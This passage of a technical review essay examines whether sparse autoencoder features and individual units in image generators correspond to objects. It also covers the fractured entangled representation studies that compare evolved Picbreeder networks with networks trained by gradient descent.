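He and colleagues write that all the attributes exceed 93% with 16 features, but their own figures for noses, age and beards do not. The first column shows that one feature is a poor guide to whether a person is smiling, even after an SAE has searched for separate features and CLIP has helped to select them, while 16 together are nearly perfect. The features are ranked by their effect on editing, so another feature might classify better. The comparison also omits the 512 original channels, so it doesn't show that the SAE improved on them.

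He and colleagues also edited faces using the best-ranked feature for each attribute, with 32 pictures per attribute. When they edited smiles, a classifier's smile score changed 4.5 times as much as its average score for the other attributes. For big noses the ratio was only 1.06, so the intended score changed barely more than the average of the others. In the church model, they show edits that make buildings look Gothic or wooden but give no comparable figures in the main results.

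These edits are weaker evidence about the model than they appear. They change the layer along a direction that the researchers trained, with CLIP's guidance, to produce the attribute, rather than along the SAE's own direction for the feature. The feature only determines the strength of the change at each position. The experiment shows that the denoiser can draw a smile when the layer is changed in a suitable direction, but the feature on its own might not produce one.

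### Features in captioned generators

The largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) studies use text-to-image generators, so they cannot show that object features emerge without labels. They are still useful for testing whether learned features are easier to interpret than single channels, and whether features that respond to an object also help generate it.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared channels and features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on captioned images. They used a version further trained on pictures with prompts that name an object and a style. For each channel or feature, they adjusted a rough starting picture over 100 steps to maximise the activation. They then judged by eye whether the result showed anything recognisable and whether it matched the pictures that naturally activated the channel or feature.

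Most pictures for raw channels were unclear. Those for channel 25 mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Pictures for SAE features were often clearer and more consistent, with features for human figures, roses, cables and waterfall foam. One feature produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The natural pictures that activated it shared a diagonal composition but no common object.

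The natural images that most activated channel 25 showed only animals, including dogs, cats and bears. The researchers take it as an example of a channel with several meanings, but in the terms used for the GANs it may well be an object-selective unit for animals. Whether it has one meaning or several depends on how broad a category we accept.

The comparison is also informal in other ways. The researchers tuned the program's settings separately for channels and features, using 30 of each. Their main examples include channel 1214 and features 9984 and 10331, which fall outside the first 30, and it is unclear how they chose them. They suggest that the pictures for channels are unclear because they rely on unnatural patterns of activity, since channel 25 reached an activation of 14.3, compared with a usual 3 to 5. But unusually high activation alone does not explain the difference, because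 the diagonal feature produced clear pictures even though it reached 10.6, compared with a highest natural activation of 3 to 4.

Steering gave weaker evidence for the features. Forcing the human-figure feature on during generation mostly produced plain grey-blue pictures, and forcing the diagonal feature on produced no consistent diagonals. As with the GAN units, a feature's activity on human figures does not show that it causes the model to generate them.

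A feature's role can also change during generation. The human-figure feature gave clear pictures at the two higher noise levels tested and plain ones at the lowest. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses SAEs to follow concepts from step to step, and notes earlier findings that a picture's coarse structure appears in the first steps. A single IoU for a unit in a denoiser would hide such changes, so a dissection would need to report the IoU at each noise level.

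In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a much larger scale. They trained 150 SAEs on two generators that had learned from captioned images, and devised 1,000 editing tasks, such as turning a table wooden or a dress red. For each task, they used SigLIP 2, a network that matches pictures with text, to choose one feature by comparing the requested change with the patches that most activated each feature. They then added that feature's direction at the object's position throughout generation and measured how much better the object matched the request.

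For comparison, the researchers generated a second picture from a prompt that included the change and used the difference between the two pictures' activations as a dense steering direction. With the best SAE, a single feature achieved 86% of this direction's improvement in one generator and 78% in the other. This is much better than the steering results in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, but the test was generous. The researchers chose the strength that gave the best score on each task, and they used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. A random direction might also produce some improvement if its strength were chosen this way, but the main comparison includes neither random directions nor single channels.

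The edits were not especially confined to the object either. In the generator where one feature reached 86%, every SAE's features changed the surroundings more than the dense direction did, but in the other generator they changed them less. All the tasks concerned colour, material, texture or similar properties of an object already in the picture, so they do not show that a single feature can insert or remove a table.

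### Objections to learned features

Interpreting an SAE feature raises the same difficulty as naming a unit, because researchers usually start from the pictures that activate it most. To test how informative these pictures are, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, showed a feature's top pictures to a language model that can read images. They then asked it which of two new pictures, similar overall, would activate the feature more. It was right 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the image collection and the network, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding pictures with low activation raised this to between 68% and 77%. The features came from networks that analyse pictures, not generators, but most names for features in diffusion models are based on the same kind of evidence.

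A feature can also be most active away from the part of the picture it responds to. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced features in CLIP back to the parts of the picture that activated them. A feature the paper calls "despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but its activity depended on spilled pills elsewhere. In one late layer, about 14 of the first 100 features had this kind of mismatch. CLIP and the generators in *D-Scope* both use attention, which moves information freely across a picture. The patches that Xu and colleagues cut out around the most active position to choose features may therefore miss what a feature responds to.

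More fundamentally, an SAE's list of features depends partly on how researchers train it. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same layer may return a different list. Researchers also choose the list's length. When He and colleagues increased it from 8,192 to 262,144 features, the share whose average activation passed a small threshold fell from 6.3% to 0.39%, but the number that passed rose from about 520 to about 1,020, with no sign of a natural stopping point. Xu and colleagues found that subtracting a typical activation before training yielded 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features usable for steering in two of their three types of SAE.

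Good reconstruction does not show which list of features is right. One SAE accounted for 99.97% of the variance in a layer while using only 1.5% of its features. A few strong directions probably dominate that layer, so an SAE can reproduce them almost perfectly without separating the many weaker ones that might correspond to objects. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) cites critiques of SAEs that include the general objection in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

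In *D-Scope*, a simpler method beat the best single SAE feature on average in both generators. It edits images using a dense direction, computed by subtracting one set of activations from another. The direction had an advantage because it was computed using a picture with the desired change, which the experimenter had to generate first. But anyone who can generate that picture has little need for an SAE to make the edit. The argument for using an SAE then depends on whether its features describe the model better, which the editing score does not measure.

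The hardest objection to answer is that selective units might appear even in untrained networks. In the work on language models described earlier, automatic scores for SAE features were sometimes about as high for random weights as for trained ones. The problem may be worse for pictures, since random filters already respond to edges, colours and textures, and pictures that share these often share an object too. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding control for a diffusion model. It would be easy to run on the uncaptioned denoiser, even without an SAE, by giving an untrained copy the same noisy photographs, looking for selective channels and checking which pictures activate them most. Some selective channels might appear by chance, but chance would be a much weaker explanation for a channel whose top pictures all show dogs' faces.

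## Networks trained to reproduce one picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair has an orderly internal structure, while the other mostly does not. By the same reasoning, a network that draws convincing kitchens may lack a well-organised internal description of kitchens. The networks in the paper are far simpler than a scene generator, but the comparison is unusually strong because both networks in a pair have practically the same output, so the output cannot explain the difference inside.

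### From coordinates to colours

Each of these networks draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. Its input is the position of a pixel and its output is the pixel's colour. With *x* and *y* for the coordinates, which run from −1 to 1, and *h*, *s* and *v* for hue, saturation and brightness, the network computes

$$(h, s, v) = f(x, y, d, 1), \qquad d = 1.4\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

Here *d* grows with the distance from the centre, and the 1 is a constant extra input. Running the network at every position of a 256×256 grid produces the whole picture.

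Each hidden unit in a coordinate network has one value at each position, so researchers can view its activity as a map. The network applies the same weights at every position, which makes a hidden unit equivalent to a channel whose filter covers only one position. The unit has only one map, which shows everything it does, whereas a unit in a scene generator has a different map for every random input, and researchers can only sample its behaviour.

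The networks mix several activation functions, including sine, cosine and a bell-shaped Gaussian, which make some regularities very easy to produce. For example, the Gaussian unit computes 2*e*^(−*x*²) − 1, which is 0.56 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. If later units receive *x* only through this unit, everything they compute is symmetric from left to right.

### Picbreeder

The orderly networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each generated by its own network, and chose one or more as parents. The program then randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Networks started small and grew, because the program could add units and connections as well as alter weights. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from.

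Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of recognisable pictures without anyone setting a target, often by noticing that one thing had begun to look like another. In the ancestry of one skull picture, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

### Two networks for the same skull

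To get a fair comparison, Kumar and colleagues first converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They replaced connections that skipped layers with units that copy a value forward unchanged. They then trained a second network with the same layers and activation functions, starting from random weights and using gradient descent to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the new network's skull looked identical to the original. They did the same for a butterfly and an apple.

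The hidden units of the evolved and trained networks differ sharply. The evolved skull network has only 24 distinct maps, and the rest are copies. Symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained skull network, none of the 12 layers before the output represents the two sides as mirror images, and many of the maps are patchworks of fine detail that resemble no part of a skull. The trained butterfly network builds the left and right wings separately. In the evolved apple network, different units correspond to the stem, the body and the background, while the trained apple network mixes them.

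Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured and entangled. A network is fractured if it stores the same pattern or rule several times in separate places, as with the two wings, instead of storing it once and reusing it. It is entangled if things that could vary independently depend on the same parts of the network, so that changing one also changes the other. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce such networks, possibly including large models, and that this structure makes it harder for networks to generalise and learn new things.

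### Changing one weight

The maps show how a network builds its picture, but not how the picture would vary. To test this, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture.

| Picture | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes one eye wink | Distortions that break the symmetry |
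| Butterfly | Recognisable changes that keep the wings symmetric | Changes that often break the symmetry |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem from side to side | A weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem |

The researchers chose published examples that show both kinds of network at their best but are still typical of most sweeps. They released the full set for all three pictures, so others can check the choice. No one has yet counted how many weights in each network have a meaningful effect.

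The test also favours the evolved networks for a reason that has little to do with gradient descent. Picbreeder changed weights at random and showed people the results. A network whose picture was ruined by small changes to its weights would have had few attractive descendants, so visitors were indirectly selecting for networks that pass this test. The trained networks were rewarded only for matching one picture, regardless of how that picture changed when their weights did. The difference between the two groups is real, but it may be due more to what each process rewarded than to how each searched for weights.

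### What the controls rule out

The odd mixture of activation functions may have put gradient descent at a disadvantage, so Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only ReLU units. Some of these networks' maps look like skulls, but with erratic fine detail that later layers cancel out, so the disorder does not depend on the unusual functions. They also tried to train the evolved wiring directly, without rewriting it in layers. In all three attempts, training stalled without producing a proper skull.

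A more serious worry is that the trained network might be orderly along directions other than its units. Symmetry allows a partial answer. If every unit *a*ᵢ in a layer has the same value at (*x*, *y*) and (−*x*, *y*), then so does every mixture of them:

$$\sum_i w_i\, a_i(-x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x, y)$$

No rotation can make a fully symmetric layer asymmetric. The trained skull network's layers contain many asymmetric units, so these layers cannot be rotated versions of fully symmetric ones. A layer could still contain a few symmetric directions among many asymmetric ones.

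Kumar and colleagues looked for better directions with principal component analysis, which finds the mixtures of units that account for most of a layer's variation. The resulting maps were slightly more orderly but still far less orderly than those of the evolved network. They also changed groups of weights along random directions. The evolved network's skull again varied sensibly, while the trained network's skull became distorted. For small changes, the effect of a mixture is roughly the sum of the separate effects, so if rotating the layer could make every direction produce a symmetric change, random mixtures would produce symmetric changes too. The distortion therefore makes it unlikely that any rotation would make the whole layer orderly, but it does not rule out a few useful directions.

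In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment and found the same general disorder, but they also showed several units of the trained network that seem to capture part of the butterfly's symmetry.

### One picture and three examples

Training on a single picture puts little pressure on a network to learn general rules. The training error depends only on whether each pixel has the right colour, so learning each of a butterfly's wings separately works as well as learning a shared rule for both. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture shows the network's response to every possible input, so they treat it as a small-scale version of everything a large model does, rather than as one output of an image generator. That is a reasonable way to study internal structure, but the network still has little pressure to generalise, because all the pixels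 are in the training set and it never has to draw a butterfly it has not seen.

The paper raises the possibility that a network trained on many skull images would learn symmetry as a general rule. It leaves the experiment to future work and notes that more examples might only produce more fracture with a lower error.

The effect of human selection is harder to separate from the other causes, because the evolved networks also grew from small ones and developed symmetry early. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) that used the same evolutionary algorithm to try to reproduce Picbreeder images without human guidance. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the algorithm alone does not explain the originals' tidiness. Sheppard and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Earle and colleagues that rebuilt Picbreeder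 and let AI agents choose the pictures. Networks from such runs could help show whether the choices have to be human.

Three pictures are also a small sample, and all are among Picbreeder's notable successes. They are enough to prove that very different structures can produce the same output, much as the theorem of Locatello and colleagues does for hidden factors, but not to estimate how often trained networks are disorderly.

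### Rewarding regular units

Sheppard and colleagues found that gradient descent can produce much more regular units if the training rewards them. They train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the one that draws the butterfly. The organizer is an autoencoder that tries to compress the drawing network's activity and then rebuild it. The drawing network minimises

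$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{picture}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}$$

The first term is the error in the picture. The second is the organizer's error in rebuilding the activity, and *λ* sets its weight. Units with simple, repeated patterns are easier to rebuild, so the drawing network can lower its total error by making its units more regular. The program rescales each unit's activity first, because otherwise the network could reduce the error just by making its units less active.

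In one version, the organizer compresses a unit's whole map of 65,536 values into two numbers, although it also receives the unit's layer and activation function. In another, it compresses the activity of a whole layer at one pixel into four numbers. The reward is zero for the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps, so that the butterfly can begin to take shape, and reaches full strength at step 5,000. The organizer learns only from the activity it already rebuilds best. If it learned from everything, it might adapt to the irregular units and remove the pressure on them to change.

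Both versions gave maps that were more often symmetric and looked more like parts of a butterfly. The networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Results varied with the random starting weights, and some runs failed to draw the butterfly properly. Gradient descent can therefore reach more regular structures, but these examples don't show that this method finds them reliably.

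It is also less clear that the units are factored, with different units controlling different parts of the picture. Compressing each map into two numbers encourages units to share a few templates, and Sheppard and colleagues report many redundant units in that version. A network could have twenty symmetric copies of the whole butterfly and no separate control over the wings and body. The researchers judged these networks by their maps and did not repeat the weight sweeps, which would have tested for separate control directly.

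Their other experiment tested whether regularity is useful. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Such networks often solve the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With a standard penalty on large weights, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. Rewarding regular activity in single hidden units reduced the median to 48,000 steps, though one of eight runs did not reach 99% within the 150,000-step limit. Rewarding regularity in the transformer's attention instead reduced the median to 8,000 steps.

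Making hidden units more regular thus did not produce the largest gain. An organizer with fixed random weights also helped in some versions. When it compressed whole layers of hidden units, the median fell to 41,000 steps, compared with 31,000 for an organizer that learned. Limiting how freely a layer's activity can vary may account for much of the benefit in that version, whatever patterns the organizer learns.

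### Pruning, wiring and depth

Some of the disorder in a trained network may come from duplicate units. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of units in the same layer that had very similar maps, removed one unit from each pair, retrained the network and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining maps were clearer and more often symmetric. Pruning to the same size by other methods did not have this effect.

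This suggests that duplicate units hid some order, but retraining may also have created it. The method cannot directly merge a unit for the left wing with one for the right, because their maps hardly overlap and so do not count as similar. Any new left-right symmetry of that kind must have come from retraining with fewer units.

The pattern of connections also matters. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved skull network's connections and retrained the other weights, the resulting units were partly regular and tended towards symmetry. This result is more encouraging than the three failed attempts by Kumar and colleagues, but it depended on the training settings, and retraining never recovered the original solution.

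Do and colleagues scored the sweeps instead of judging them by eye. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a model that can read images whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Their pruned networks scored at least 0.05 on all three pictures, while three standard pruning methods scored 0. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers. Pictures that compress less well tended to need more layers, but predictions of the number have a margin of six layers either way.

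A score like this measures robustness more than organisation. A weight that does nothing passes the test, and so does one that changes the mouth and eyes together if the result is still a skull. A score of 0 is also hard to interpret, because a pruned network that no longer draws a skull would score 0 whatever its internal structure.

The theory offered for the narrow range is weaker than the experiments. For networks with *L* layers of *W* units and a picture built from *P* parts, Do and colleagues give an upper limit on the share *ρ* of successful networks that use one separate set of units per part:

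$$\rho \le \frac{W!}{(W-P)!\; W^{P(L-1)}}$$

They argue that this share approaches 1 at the ideal size. For three parts, the ideal size is two layers of six units, for which the formula gives 120/216, or 0.56. Their table lists 0.0026 for the same case. Neither figure is near 1, and even an upper limit near 1 would not show that the share itself is near 1.

Kevin Xu measured regularity in such networks with total variation, another possible metric, in a 2026 undergraduate thesis that Sheppard and colleagues cite. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of a map, so it is high for the fine patchwork in trained networks. But it does not measure symmetry or reuse. A smooth map of one wing has a lower total variation than a map of both, although a unit for both wings is the less fractured solution. Comparing each map with its mirror image could easily add a score for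 symmetry.

Researchers also disagree about how common the problem is. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) that the internal structure of networks is easier to understand than researchers had thought. Sheppard and colleagues reply that describing a structure is different from judging whether it is good.

### Many units for one object

In scene generators, the obvious candidate for fracture is a large group of units that match the same object, such as the 65 sofa units in layer4 of the living-room generator. The group could be fractured if, for example, some units drew sofas beside windows and others drew the same kinds of sofa beside doors, with separate rules for arms and cushions in each set. But the units could also be harmless duplicates whose signals later layers add together, or they could be sensibly specialized, with some for leather, some for fabric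 and some for the backs of sofas.

Overlap scores cannot show whether the sofa units are duplicates, useful variety or a sign of fracture, but further measurements could. Duplicates would have strongly correlated maps across many pictures. If the maps differ, researchers could compare the sofas that activate each unit. Differences in material or shape would point to useful variety, while similar sofas in different surroundings would suggest fracture. For a stronger test, researchers could find a change to the activations that widens the arms of sofas beside windows, then apply it to sofas beside doors. If the generator reuses one rule for arms, the change should widen those arms too.

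The interventions on scene generators are evidence against the worst kind of entanglement. Ablating tree units left the buildings much as they were, and inserted doors suited the walls around them. But Bau and colleagues chose those units because they matched an object, while Kumar and colleagues could sweep every weight. Random changes would be a closer comparison to that sweep, and ablating 20 random units of layer4 did almost no harm to the pictures. This may be due to the network's size as much as to good structure. One 3×3 convolution between two sets of 512 channels has nearly 2.4 million weights, so a single weight or unit matters much less than in a network that draws only a skull.

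Two differences also suggest that scene generators would be less fractured. They apply the same filters across the image, which builds in some reuse, whereas a coordinate network receives position as input and has to learn any relation between the butterfly's two sides. Scene generators must also turn every random input into a plausible picture. Unlike copying one butterfly, this encourages sensible variation. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found meaningful directions of change in the inputs and activations of GANs, but note that their own sweeps change weights.

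But the orderly units disappeared when Do and colleagues trained one coordinate network on three pictures, using the same pruning as before. Three pictures with little in common share few rules, so training on a collection of kitchens might have the opposite effect. Researchers could extend the coordinate-network comparison to scenes by training two generators on the same photographs, one with an organizer and one without, until their pictures were equally realistic. They could then check whether the generator with the organizer needs fewer units per object, and whether changes to those units carry over better from one room to another.
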